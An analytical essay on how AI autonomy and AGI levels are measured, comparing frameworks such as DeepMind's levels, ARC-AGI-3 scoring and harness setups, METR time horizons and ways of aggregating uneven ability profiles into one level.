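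Feng, McDonald and Zhang propose that independent bodies issue certificates stating the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. A certificate would lapse if the developer changed the agent's tools or environment, much as an instrument's NASA readiness rating drops when it is used in a new spacecraft.

Their proposed test is harder to reconcile with their definition. In an "assisted evaluation", the agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If its success rate is below a chosen threshold, a person gives it a little more help in each round until it passes, and the help it needed determines its level. If the threshold is 80%, an agent that scores 55% alone, 65% with approvals and 85% with advice is an L3 agent. If its developer installs a better model that scores 82% alone, it becomes an L5 agent, although nobody has changed the rules about when it consults the user, so the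 test has measured ability. The test would also rate the original agent L3 even if a customer were running it with no supervision.

### Four scales instead of two

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, treat autonomy as a property of the agent, its capacity to act without outside direction. They grade it from A.0 to A.5, adapting the SAE driving levels, and add three more scales:

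- **Efficacy (E.0 to E.5)** is how much an agent can change its surroundings, and how much those surroundings matter to people.
- **Goal complexity (GC.0 to GC.5)** runs from no goal, through a single direct one, to goals that the agent breaks into many competing parts and finally to goals it generates itself.
- **Generality (G.0 to G.5)** runs from nothing, through one task, a family of related tasks and several different fields, to most and then all human cognitive tasks.

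Kasirzadeh and Gabriel propose a generality scale in response to DeepMind's two columns, narrow and general. They argue that generality comes in degrees, and that forecasting an agent's effects requires knowing how general it is. A program that gains new abilities moves up their scale, but its level on DeepMind's grid can drop.

They rated four systems:

| Scale | Waymo's driverless car | Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | ChatGPT-3.5 | AlphaGo |
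|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A.4 | A.3 | A.2 | A.3 |
| Efficacy | E.4 | E.3 | E.2 | E.1 |
| Goal complexity | GC.4 | GC.4 | GC.3 | GC.2 |
| Generality | G.2 | G.3 | G.3 | G.1 |

Waymo's car has more autonomy than Claude but less generality, and a single scale could not show both differences. But none of the profile's four scales measures how well a system performs compared with people, so the profile can supplement a DeepMind rating but can't replace it.

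The efficacy scale combines three degrees of impact with three kinds of environment: simulated, "mediated" (the agent affects the world only through people) and physical. Its values equal the number of steps up one list plus the number up the other, the kind of arithmetic on ordinal labels that Kujawski criticised in readiness levels. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel do call the matrix a heuristic and expect others to adjust the weights. A more practical problem is that none of the three environments covers an agent that deletes a company's real database without a human in between.

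### How independently agents worked in 2026

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) graded 30 products from L1 to L5 and found that most covered a range of levels. The five browser agents were at L4 or L5, and two of them gave users no way to step in once a task had begun. On business platforms, the AI often assisted people at L1 or L2 while they designed an agent, and the finished agent then ran at L3 to L5, triggered by events such as an incoming email.

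Those grades describe what products allow. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people used Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The median turn, measured from when the agent starts working to when it stops, lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in early October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. It rose smoothly, without jumping when new models came out, which suggests that capability was not the only cause. Other possible causes, according to Anthropic, include growing trust among heavy users, more ambitious tasks and improvements to the product.

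As people gained experience with the agent, they moved from checking every step to watching and intervening. New users let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

Anthropic concluded that models could handle more autonomy than people gave them. Part of its evidence was an estimate by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person nearly five hours. Comparing this estimate with Anthropic's own data is weak evidence, as Anthropic partly concedes, because METR measures how long a person would work and Anthropic measured how long the agent ran.

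How much an agent does alone also depends on who gives the instructions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. A typical instruction led to five actions when it came from a novice and twelve when it came from an expert. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made about 80% of the decisions about how to do it.

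Organisations can allow AI models less independence even as the models improve. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reported a survey of organisations that deploy autonomous agents. In July, 75% allowed some changes to live systems without human review or were preparing to within a year. In August, 56% did. The drop may partly reflect who answered, but no model lost any ability that month.

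### One model in three settings

Suppose a programmer has 100 bugs to fix and uses the same model in three ways. In the first, the programmer pastes code into a chat window, reads the answer and tries it out. In the second, the model works in a coding tool where it can open files and run tests, but the programmer edits its plan and approves every command. In the third, the model has the same tools and works through the list for a day while the programmer is away. The numbers of bugs fixed are invented.

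| | Chat window | Coding tool with approvals | Unattended for a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Same | Same | Same |
| Tools | None | Files and tests | Files and tests |
| Autonomy on DeepMind's table | 2: Consultant | 3: Collaborator | 5: Agent, if it is reliable enough |
| User's role | L1: Operator | L2: Collaborator | L5: Observer |
| Bugs fixed | 50 | 85 | 70 |

The bare model has the same capability rating in all three columns. A rating of the whole system, which Burnell and colleagues prefer, can rise between the first column and the second because the model can now test its own work. It should not change between the second and the third because the tools are identical. The programmer supplied the extra 15 fixes by catching mistakes before they spread, so 85 is the score of the programmer and the system together.

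*HERA* (2026) describes a laboratory agent that measures quantum devices in two modes. In supervised mode it writes each measurement step for an operator to run, and in autonomous mode it runs the steps itself. The researchers counted every message the operator sent after granting autonomy as an intervention, however minor. The agent switches back to supervised mode if it detects a possible danger to the equipment, so its autonomy level can change during a session.

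The middle column applies only if the programmer reads the commands. Someone who clicks "approve" 200 times without looking is effectively running the agent unattended. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends checking how long approvals take and how often reviewers edit or reject a proposal. Testers can also insert wrong proposals, blocked from taking effect, to see whether reviewers notice.

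A lower autonomy level also doesn't rule out particular kinds of failure. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) sorted 695 incidents into 12 kinds and found every kind at both of the autonomy levels it compared. The failures differed between levels in their form, how far they reached and whether anyone could undo them. A collection of incidents can't show how often each kind of failure happens, so approvals may still prevent many failures.

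### Is working alone an ability?

OpenAI's third level, agents that can spend several days acting for a user, includes independence in a scale of capability. Someone who strictly separates the two would call this a mistake, because a developer could turn a chatbot into an "agent" by removing the approval button, and a cautious customer could reverse this by restoring it, without changing what the model can do. The survey of businesses supports this view, and so does the smooth growth in Claude Code's longest turns.

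The case against this separation is that a day of unsupervised work requires abilities that short tasks don't test. Suppose a system gets each hour of work right 98% of the time, any uncorrected mistake ruins the result, and mistakes are independent. It will finish a 24-hour job correctly with probability 0.98²⁴, or about 62%. A second system that makes the same number of mistakes but notices and repairs half of them will succeed with probability 0.99²⁴, or about 79%. The two might look equally good if a person checked their work every hour, so the difference would show only when they worked unsupervised.

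Some researchers measure autonomy by how often a system succeeds. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) groups tasks by complexity and uses an agent's success rate in each group to estimate how autonomously it can work. OpenAI published similar figures for its own research in November 2026. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), in October agents working without human help completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. The kind of work mattered at least as much as its length, with a success rate of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users.

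I don't expect either camp to give up the word "autonomy", but they are measuring different things. One is how long a system can work reliably without help, which is a capability that a tester can measure by withholding help. The other is how long people let it work without help, which describes how it is used. OpenAI's wording, "can spend several days", fits the capability, so a system whose owner approves every command could still reach that level if it passed an unattended test. Running time alone is poor evidence for either. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) found that the heaviest 1% of the company's own users regularly logged more than 60 agent-hours in a day, which they could do only by running many agents at once.

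Withholding all help has a drawback, however, because knowing when to ask is one of the abilities Morris and colleagues wanted from a general system. Anthropic found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It also sometimes stopped to request passwords or access it didn't have. A test that counts every question as a failure would favour a system that guesses. In a fairer test, a person would answer only what the system could not have found out for itself, and the system would lose marks for asking anything else.

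## Testing a system against a human baseline

A capability level compares a system with people, so someone has to give both the same tasks. Morris and colleagues skipped this step in 2023 and placed chatbots on Google DeepMind's grid by impression. In March 2026, Burnell and colleagues described how to do the measurement. Testers work out what share of a human sample the system outperforms in each of ten cognitive faculties:

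- **Perception:** taking in images, sound and text
- **Generation:** producing text, speech or actions, such as mouse movements
- **Attention:** focusing on what matters for the task
- **Learning:** gaining knowledge and skills from experience or instruction
- **Memory:** storing information and retrieving it later
- **Reasoning:** drawing valid conclusions
- **Metacognition:** monitoring and controlling one's own thinking
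- **Executive functions:** planning, holding back impulses and switching approach
- **Problem solving:** finding solutions in a particular field
- **Social cognition:** interpreting social situations and responding suitably

Problem solving and social cognition draw on several of the other faculties. Burnell and colleagues took the list from research on human thinking. They expect a system with a serious weakness in any faculty to fail at some real tasks that most people can do, but concede that researchers have yet to show how each faculty relates to practical work.

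### From tasks to a profile

Each task should isolate one faculty, so that a low score identifies a particular weakness. The tasks should be secret, because a system that has already seen the answers may only be repeating them. An independent third party audits the tasks and the results. Testers vary the format, since the format itself can affect scores. They also include tasks that people find easy and machines find hard.

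The human sample consists of adults with at least an upper secondary education, who get the same instructions, answer format and tools as the system. Testers calculate a score for every person and every system on each faculty, and the system's percentiles on the ten faculties make up its profile. Turning that profile into a single level requires a further rule.

A profile also needs margins of error, because the same system can give very different answers when testers repeat a task, especially a long one. A task may measure something other than the intended faculty. For example, if a system can search the internet during a history quiz, the quiz measures how well it searches rather than what it remembers.

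### How a new baseline can raise a level

The 2023 grid ranks systems among adults who have the relevant skill, while the 2026 sample also includes people without it. Suppose 100 adults take a test of medical knowledge, which the framework counts as a kind of memory. Ten have medical training, and they outscore the other 90. An AI system that beats all 90 untrained people and three of the trained ones outscores 93% of the full sample but only 30% of the trained group.

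| Comparison group | People the system beats | Percentile | Level under the 2023 cut-offs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults with medical training | 3 of 10 | 30th | 1: Emerging |
| All adults in the sample | 93 of 100 | 93rd | 3: Expert |

If someone attached the 2023 level names to the 2026 percentiles, the system would gain two levels without any change in its abilities. Burnell and colleagues don't attach those names to their percentiles.

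### Early uses of the framework

Burnell and colleagues found few good tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Google DeepMind and Kaggle, a company that hosts data-science contests, therefore ran a public competition to design benchmarks for those four faculties and for executive functions. *Kaggle AGI Progress 2026* (2026), by an entrant in the executive functions track, describes the aim as separating real problem solving from recall of training data. A new benchmark supplies only the tasks, so someone must still test a representative sample of people before its scores can be converted to percentiles.

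Other researchers have used the ten faculties without the human comparison. *Gubernaut* (2026) describes an add-on that regulates simulated emotion in AI agents, and uses the list to specify which faculties the add-on might affect. It compares the same agent with and without the add-on, which is a sensible way to test a component but can't show how the agent performs relative to people.

*A Definition of AGI* uses a different list of ten abilities and takes a well-educated adult as its standard. It scored GPT-4 at 27% and GPT-5 at 57%. These scores measure progress toward the standard and are not percentiles, so GPT-5's score doesn't mean that it outperformed 57% of adults.

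### Who "humans" are in practice

Few benchmarks take their human baseline from anything close to a representative sample. *VISTA* (2026), a paper on software that helps models play visual games, compares results with those of a different group of people on each of three benchmarks. For ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games, the organisers tested 486 members of the public. For AI GameStore, researchers recruited 106 people through Prolific, an online service. For BabyVision, researchers tested 16 adults with at least a bachelor's degree.

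Sixteen people are too few to establish a high percentile. A system at the 90th percentile of a population has about a 19% chance (0.9¹⁶) of beating all 16 people in a random sample. If it did, a careless reader of DeepMind's grid might call it Superhuman.

### How ARC-AGI-3 compares systems with people

The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit, released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. Players see a coloured grid and get no instructions, so they have to discover both the rules and the goal. As the foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains, the score depends on how many actions a system takes. If the human baseline for a level is *h* actions and the system needs *a*, it scores

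S = (*h*/*a*)²

with a cap for systems that beat the baseline by a wide margin. A system that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for the level, and one that needs ten times as many would get 1%. In practice, testers stop a system at five times the human count, so anything that would have scored below about 4% gets zero. Later levels count for more than earlier ones.

The baseline is stricter than typical human performance. Ten people try each game, and the foundation keeps the game if at least two of them finish it. It then calculates *h* only from the people who completed the level, so if five did, *h* is the third-best count among those five. The foundation's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games means that some people solved each one, not that a typical person would solve them all. OpenAI estimated from the records of play on the public games that the average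 human tester would score 48%, so a system could do better than the average tester and still be far below 100%.

### The same model in two test setups

GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 in July 2026, although it had already solved long-standing problems in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the low score to the software that connected the model to the games. This software discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also deleted the oldest moves once the history exceeded 175,000 characters.

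OpenAI ran the public games again with two settings from its own products. One kept the reasoning between moves, and the other, called compaction, summarised old history instead of deleting it. Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. The Decoder reported ARC Prize's reply that it uses one method for every developer's official scores to keep comparisons fair.

ARC Prize has published results for both kinds of setup since GPT-6 Astra came out in September. Its standard setup gives every model the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes the model writes for itself. The "provider adapter" uses the developer's features for preserving reasoning and compacting history. The scores for GPT-6 Astra come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and most of the others come from Faisal (2026), *ARC Prize 2026*.

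| Model | Standard setup | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% (probably) |

The last figure comes from ARC Prize's *Results*, a list that doesn't include the setup used. The figure is probably an adapter score, because the list's figures for the other three models match their adapter scores. The setup changes the ranking as well as the scores. Claude Fable 5.2 scores higher than GPT-6.2 Astra on the standard setup but lower with the adapter.

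Memory seems to explain much of the gap. With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% even when testers set its reasoning effort to "none". That was 34 points above its best score on the standard setup.

ARC Prize argues that the standard setup compares models under identical conditions, and that a future AGI should be able to cope with them. OpenAI argues for the adapter because it trains and sells its models with these settings, so a test without them measures something that customers don't use. I find OpenAI's argument more convincing for comparing models with people, because the human players could remember their own plans from one move to the next, and Burnell and colleagues want people and systems to work under the same conditions. The standard setup is better for comparing different developers' models.

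Comparing scores from different setups is harder to defend. Many news reports compare GPT-6 Astra's 99.9%, quoted in OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra*, with Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that TNW had done the same, and gives the like-for-like scores as 62.7% for Astra and 7.8% for Sol. ARC Prize's own list puts the mismatched scores in one column.

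ARC-AGI-3 does not test all ten faculties in either setup. ARC Prize declined to call GPT-6 Astra an AGI because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world.

### When the helper does the work

An adapter that any customer can use for any task is different from software written to beat one test. According to the blog Noqta, François Chollet, who designed the ARC benchmarks, accepts general-purpose settings open to all users but not a setup "custom-made to solve the benchmark".

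ARC Prize has evidence for this distinction. It hired researchers to build helper software while looking at only three public games, then tested the software on the rest. On a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% alone and 97.1% with the software. On another game, it scored 0% with or without it. The researchers had supplied a strategy that happened to fit some games but not others.

Extensive engineering can also make up for a weaker model. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent, built on an open model, that tests guesses about a game's rules and saves the confirmed ones in files. Running offline on one graphics processor for nine hours, it scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard of ARC Prize's competition. That is higher than GPT-6.2 Astra's standard score, but the competition uses different games, and Frieder's agent was built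 specifically for them. The score is therefore good evidence of the agent's ability at these games, but only weak evidence about the underlying model.

### Leaks, tools and limits

Keeping a test's tasks private only partly protects it from contamination. The earlier ARC benchmarks had private tasks too, but a developer could have a model invent similar puzzles, check its own solutions and train on millions of them. ARC Prize suspects that something like this happened, intentionally or not. While solving one puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly matched numbers to the colours used in ARC tasks, although the testers hadn't mentioned ARC or the colours.

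For ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize bars developers from retaining the private games and watches for changes in the gap between public and private scores. Outsiders may struggle to interpret that gap, because ARC Prize described the private games as much harder than the public ones in its paper, but in its later testing policy it treats the public games as harder than the private set it uses for leading models.

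Tools can also skew a comparison. In a separate experiment, ARC Prize let GPT-6 Astra write and run code, and the model wrote a maze solver and other programs for individual games. The human players had neither a code interpreter nor a scratch pad, so ARC Prize treats the result as the joint performance of the model and its tools.

People and models also face different limits on time and money. People had 30 minutes per game, while a model can deliberate at length between moves without losing points, because thinking doesn't count as an action. GPT-6 Astra's best standard run cost $26,098 for 55 games, or about $475 each, while ARC Prize paid people about $13 per attempted game before bonuses. ARC Prize caps a run at $10,000 in its testing policy, but all 12 runs it published for GPT-6 Astra cost more, so enforcing the cap would have left no complete run to score.

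ARC Prize also reports only one run at each setting. On the standard setup, GPT-6 Astra scored 35.2% with no reasoning effort and 17.5% with low effort. More reasoning may have lowered the score, or one of the runs may have been lucky, and it would take repeated runs to tell which.

### Fifty percent or eighty

A rater who measures the length of task a system can finish must also decide how often it has to succeed. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, ranks tasks by how long they take a skilled person and estimates the task length at which a model's success rate falls to a given level. Its estimates for two models from late 2025 show how much the choice of success rate matters.

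| Model | 50% success | 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 27 minutes |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 2 hours 42 minutes | 32 minutes |

Claude Opus 4.5 was well ahead at 50% and slightly behind at 80%, but METR's margins of error are wide enough that either ranking could be wrong.

The fall is steeper than random mistakes at a constant rate would produce. If a model had the same chance of failing in every minute of work, its success rate on a task of length *t* would be 0.5^(*t*/*T*), where *T* is the length at which it succeeds half the time. Setting this equal to 0.8 gives *t* ≈ 0.32*T*, or about 93 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. METR's estimate was less than a third of that. The most likely reason is that the model failed at some kinds of task even when they were short, so shorter tasks alone would not have made it reliable.

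OpenAI's unpublished draft set a one-hour standard for Level 2. On METR's tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 would have met that standard if the required success rate was 50%, but not if it was 80%.

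## Giving one level to a system with uneven abilities

An aggregation rule turns a system's ten percentiles into one level on Google DeepMind's grid, and the choice of rule can change the result by two levels.

The percentiles below rank an invented system among adults who have the relevant skill, as the grid requires. The abilities are the ten faculties that Burnell and colleagues listed.

| Ability | Percentile | Level for that ability alone |
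|---|---|---|
| Generation | 99th | 4: Exceptional (originally Virtuoso) |
| Problem solving | 97th | 3: Expert |
| Reasoning | 95th | 3: Expert |
| Memory | 92nd | 3: Expert |
| Perception | 90th | 3: Expert |
| Executive functions | 85th | 2: Competent |
| Attention | 70th | 2: Competent |
| Social cognition | 55th | 2: Competent |
| Metacognition | 40th | 1: Emerging |
| Learning | 20th | 1: Emerging |

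A rater could base a system's level on its weakest ability, its average across abilities, or the percentile it reaches in a required share of them. If the required share is 80% of ten abilities, for example, the eighth-best ability decides the level.

| Aggregation rule | Deciding percentile | Level on DeepMind's grid |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 20 | 1: Emerging AGI |
| At least 90% of abilities | 40 | 1: Emerging AGI |
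| At least 80% of abilities | 55 | 2: Competent AGI |
| Average | 74.3 | 2: Competent AGI |
| More than half of abilities | 85 | 2: Competent AGI |
| At least half of abilities | 90 | 3: Expert AGI |

DeepMind's 2023 paper is inconsistent about the share of tasks a system must perform at a given level. If abilities are counted as tasks, a rater could cite the paper to classify this system as either Emerging AGI (requiring a 90% share) or Competent AGI (requiring a majority). Requiring "half" rather than "more than half" would also change the system's level.

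### When strengths make up for weaknesses

A rater who uses the minimum assumes that strengths never make up for a weakness. The example system would remain Emerging AGI even if it became superhuman at everything except learning. This assumption is reasonable for a job that needs every ability at once. Chojecki's AAI Scale works the same way, with a threshold in every family of tests. The minimum is also the rule most affected by chance errors in testing, because the lowest of ten measured scores is often too low by chance.

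Averaging instead assumes that a point gained in one ability fully makes up for a point lost in another. The example system's learning score could drop to zero and its average would still be 72.3, well within the Competent level.

An average of percentiles is also not a percentile, because people's abilities are uneven too. Suppose the same adults took all ten tests. If their abilities were unrelated, a system averaging 74.3 would outscore more than 99% of them, since hardly anyone does well at ten unrelated things. If their abilities were perfectly correlated, it would outscore about 74%. Human abilities are partly correlated, so the true figure is in between, and a rater who compares 74.3 directly with the grid's cut-offs is probably placing the system too low.

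If a system has to reach a level in only a set share of abilities, its scores in the rest don't affect the result. With an 80% share, learning and metacognition could both fall to zero without changing the level. The result also depends on how the testers divide up abilities. They might split learning into learning from instruction and learning from experience, with the system at the 20th percentile in both. It would then need nine of eleven abilities instead of eight of ten. Its ninth-best ability is at the 40th percentile, so it would drop from Competent to Emerging even though its abilities hadn't changed.

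Strengths sometimes compensate for weaknesses. *A Definition of AGI* says that developers get around a model's inability to form lasting memories by giving it a very long text to read each time, such as all the code in a project. This takes a lot of computation, and it fails when a task depends on days or weeks of accumulated experience.

A system may lack the ability it needs to compensate for its weaknesses. Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026), in *Cognitive Dark Matter*, asked three leading models of late 2025 to build a web app for practising chess endgames. The models wrote competent code for the board but often filled it with impossible positions. Claude Code could have checked the positions with the chess software it had already loaded, but it persisted with its original approach. Mineault and colleagues attribute this to poor metacognition, since a person who knows about a weakness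 can work around it. In the example, metacognition is the system's second-weakest ability, which is a reason to doubt that its strengths will make up for its weaknesses.

How much a weakness matters also depends on how often people run into it. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) compares a model's knowledge to a bridge whose supports are alternately 2 and 8 metres apart. The average gap is 5 metres, but the long gaps make up 80% of the distance, so the gap beneath someone crossing averages 6.8 metres. Similarly, if half of an office's tasks depended on learning and the rest drew evenly on the other nine abilities, the example's weighted average would be about 50 instead of 74.3. For that office, the system would be on the border between Emerging and Competent.

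### The AGI score

The best-known attempt to reduce a profile to one number is *A Definition of AGI*, which Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety wrote with 32 co-authors in 2025. They took ten domains from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, psychologists' classification of human mental abilities based on decades of test results. Each domain contributes up to 10 percentage points, and a system that scores 100% matches a highly proficient, well-educated adult.

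| Domain | What it covers | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Understanding and producing text | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving unfamiliar problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information in mind | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | Retaining new experiences | 0% | 0% |
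| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge fluently and accurately | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Interpreting and producing images | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

GPT-5's total is more than twice GPT-4's, but the two models tie at zero if each is rated by its lowest score, because neither got any credit for storing long-term memories. A tester might check this ability by asking for a grocery list from an earlier conversation or the ending of a draft novel the model read the day before.

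Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the total score can mislead. A system could score 90% with no long-term memory storage, and they say this "amnesia" would severely limit it, so they recommend publishing the profile as well. They also compare a mind to an engine held back by its worst parts. That comparison supports using the lowest score and fits poorly with adding the scores together.

The weights are another weak point. The paper gives every domain 10% to reward breadth, but concedes that other weights would be reasonable. Three of its ten domains concern memory, whereas Burnell and colleagues have one faculty for memory and another for learning. Some of the smaller weights also look odd, such as 1% for moving a mouse pointer quickly when all of calculus gets 2%.

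A more basic objection is that a classification of human abilities may not suit machines. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) calls abilities such as working memory and processing speed "not very insightful" for AI systems. Those two make up a fifth of the AGI score. Graders can also disagree about the score, because the paper that defines it specifies tasks rather than a fixed test, and people grade the answers by their own judgement.

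The project's website, *A Definition of AGI*, lists scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. The 57% is the score of a model from 2025, so it doesn't measure the models of late 2026.

### Do models differ in one way or many?

A single number would lose little information if the models that were better at one thing were better at everything. Researchers test this with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models. If that sum captures nearly all the variation, you can guess a model's individual scores fairly well from its overall score.

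Models tend to rank in a similar order across benchmarks. Epoch AI, a research group, compared rankings on 17 benchmarks and found a median correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The correlation was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for those in different categories. Epoch AI points out that comparing models released years apart inflates such figures, because the newer model is better at almost any task.

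In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component captured about half the variation in models' benchmark scores. A second component, only borderline significant, separated models that were good at working as agents from those that were better at vision and advanced mathematics. It was named "Claudiness" because Anthropic's Claude models dominated the agentic group.

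David Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute reports a much larger first component in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*. He collected scores for 39 models on 14 benchmarks, though 58% of the possible scores were missing. For the 19 models with complete results on five benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, science and coding, one component accounted for 90% of the variation, and for 77% after Krakauer removed the general improvement over time. The usual figure in tests of people is 40–60%. Epoch AI's lower figure may reflect its wider range of tests, which included video and computer use.

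The "fall" in Krakauer's title comes from comparing periods, using four benchmarks:

| Period | Models | Variation captured by the first component |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

Krakauer's explanation is that developers stopped building their models in the same way and the models began to specialise. This is plausible, but four models are too few to establish it, and he could not confirm a second component in any group large enough to test. Some of the older benchmarks were also becoming too easy for the best models, which could weaken the correlations by itself.

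Meng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CurveShift*, asked whether one number can describe progress on easy and hard tasks alike. Their starting point was the Rasch model, in which a system's probability *p* of completing a task depends only on its ability θ and the task's difficulty *b*:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = θ − *b*

In METR's data on tasks of different lengths, success on tasks that take a person 15 to 60 minutes rose by 37 percentage points a year after September 2024, compared with 6 before. Success on tasks of less than a minute stopped rising. A Rasch model fitted to the data predicts nearly the same pattern, with a rise of 39 points a year for the 15-to-60-minute tasks, so the pattern needn't mean that newer models have a particular talent for longer tasks. Older models could already do most of the short tasks, which left little room for improvement. Only tasks of more than four hours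 improved clearly faster than predicted, by 21 points a year instead of 13.

Newer models usually come with newer helper software, so this extra gain might not be due to the models. Meng and colleagues therefore turned to LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest problems that models solve without such software, using results for 66 models on 1,055 problems. They estimated each model's ability from the easy and medium problems, then checked whether it did better than expected on the hard ones. Models released since September 2024 beat expectations by 0.40 on the equation's logarithmic scale, enough to raise a success rate of 18% to about 25%. The effect depended heavily on OpenAI's models. Without them, the estimate before a small correction for bias fell from 0.45 to 0.15. The test also covered only contest programming, so it doesn't show whether a model's memory keeps up with its reasoning.

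All of these results share a broader problem when used to defend a single AGI level. They describe how models differ from one another, while a level describes how a model compares with people. Suppose two more systems have the same profile as the example, except that one is 5 percentile points lower in every ability and the other is 10 points lower. One component would capture all the variation among the three systems, yet the abilities of each would still be extremely uneven by human standards.

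The ADeLe Team, the group behind Zhou and colleagues' work, makes the related criticism that an ability every model has, or every model lacks, produces no variation and so can't show up as a factor. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for long-term memory storage, so comparing the two would not reveal their most serious shared weakness. The team also notes that different studies have found one, two or three factors, and attributes the disagreement to changing sets of models and narrow sets of tests.

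### Rating tasks and models on the same scales

Zhou and colleagues avoid factor analysis by choosing the abilities in advance. They wrote 18 scales, each running from 0 (the task doesn't need this) to 5 and above. Eleven cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning, and five cover fields of knowledge. The other two cover how unusual a question is and how much work it involves. The amount of work matters because a model that is good at arithmetic can still get a page of ten easy sums wrong through one slip.

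A language model uses the written descriptions to rate each question on every scale. For example, a classic puzzle asks where Sally will look for a marble that Anne moved while she was away. It might get a 4 for understanding other minds and a 0 for quantitative reasoning. Zhou and colleagues rated 16,108 questions this way, gave them to 15 models and worked out from the results how high a demand each model could meet on each scale.

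Tasks and models are rated on the same scales, so a user can compare them directly. In the paper's illustration, a system has levels of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four abilities, and a task requires levels of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The system will probably fail because the task requires a 4 in the second ability, where the system has a 2. Their averages would suggest success, since the system averages 2.25 and the task averages 1.25.

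To predict results, Zhou and colleagues trained a separate program on the demand ratings and each model's past results. The ADeLe Team reports the program's accuracy as the probability that it gives a higher chance of success to a randomly chosen task the model completed than to a randomly chosen task it failed. Guessing would score 0.5. On kinds of task new to the program, it scored between 0.73 and 0.85, depending on the model. The predictions are useful but far from certain, and someone deciding whether to trust a system with a dangerous job would want better ones.

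The scales also help to check what a benchmark measures. The team examined whether 14 benchmarks tested the abilities their designers claimed, and only those. The best scored 40% and nine scored 0%. A profile can therefore be wrong even before anyone aggregates it, because a low score labelled "reasoning" might reflect missing knowledge.

These results come from text-based models no newer than OpenAI's o1 generation. The ADeLe Team says much more powerful models and agents have appeared since, and is asking other researchers to help develop new versions of ADeLe. The ability levels are also not percentiles of skilled adults, so a rater can't convert them directly into DeepMind levels.

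### A profile, a level or both

The case for publishing only a profile is that people use systems for particular jobs. A clinic that wants letters drafted would care about the example system's generation (99th percentile) and social cognition (55th percentile), but might not care about its learning. In Gans's comparison, someone who can see the supports can cross the 2-metre gaps and avoid the 8-metre ones. The OECD's indicators follow this approach, and Krakauer wants researchers to put less emphasis on general intelligence.

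A profile also has gaps. Mineault and colleagues looked at the benchmarks that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI published with three models in late 2025 and found that abilities such as metacognition, social reasoning and lifelong learning were badly underrepresented. A profile can't show a weakness in an ability that nobody tests. Ten separate scores also don't rank two systems unless one system scores at least as high as the other on all ten, and a company can choose to quote only the best score in its marketing.

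Some decisions need a single level. If a contract takes effect when a system reaches Expert AGI, for example, the parties have to decide whether it has, even if only five of its ten abilities are at that level. A single scale also makes it easier to follow progress over many years. Epoch AI says its Epoch Capabilities Index can compare models so far apart in time that any one benchmark would have become too easy. But an index built to compare models doesn't establish where levels defined by human performance belong on its scale.

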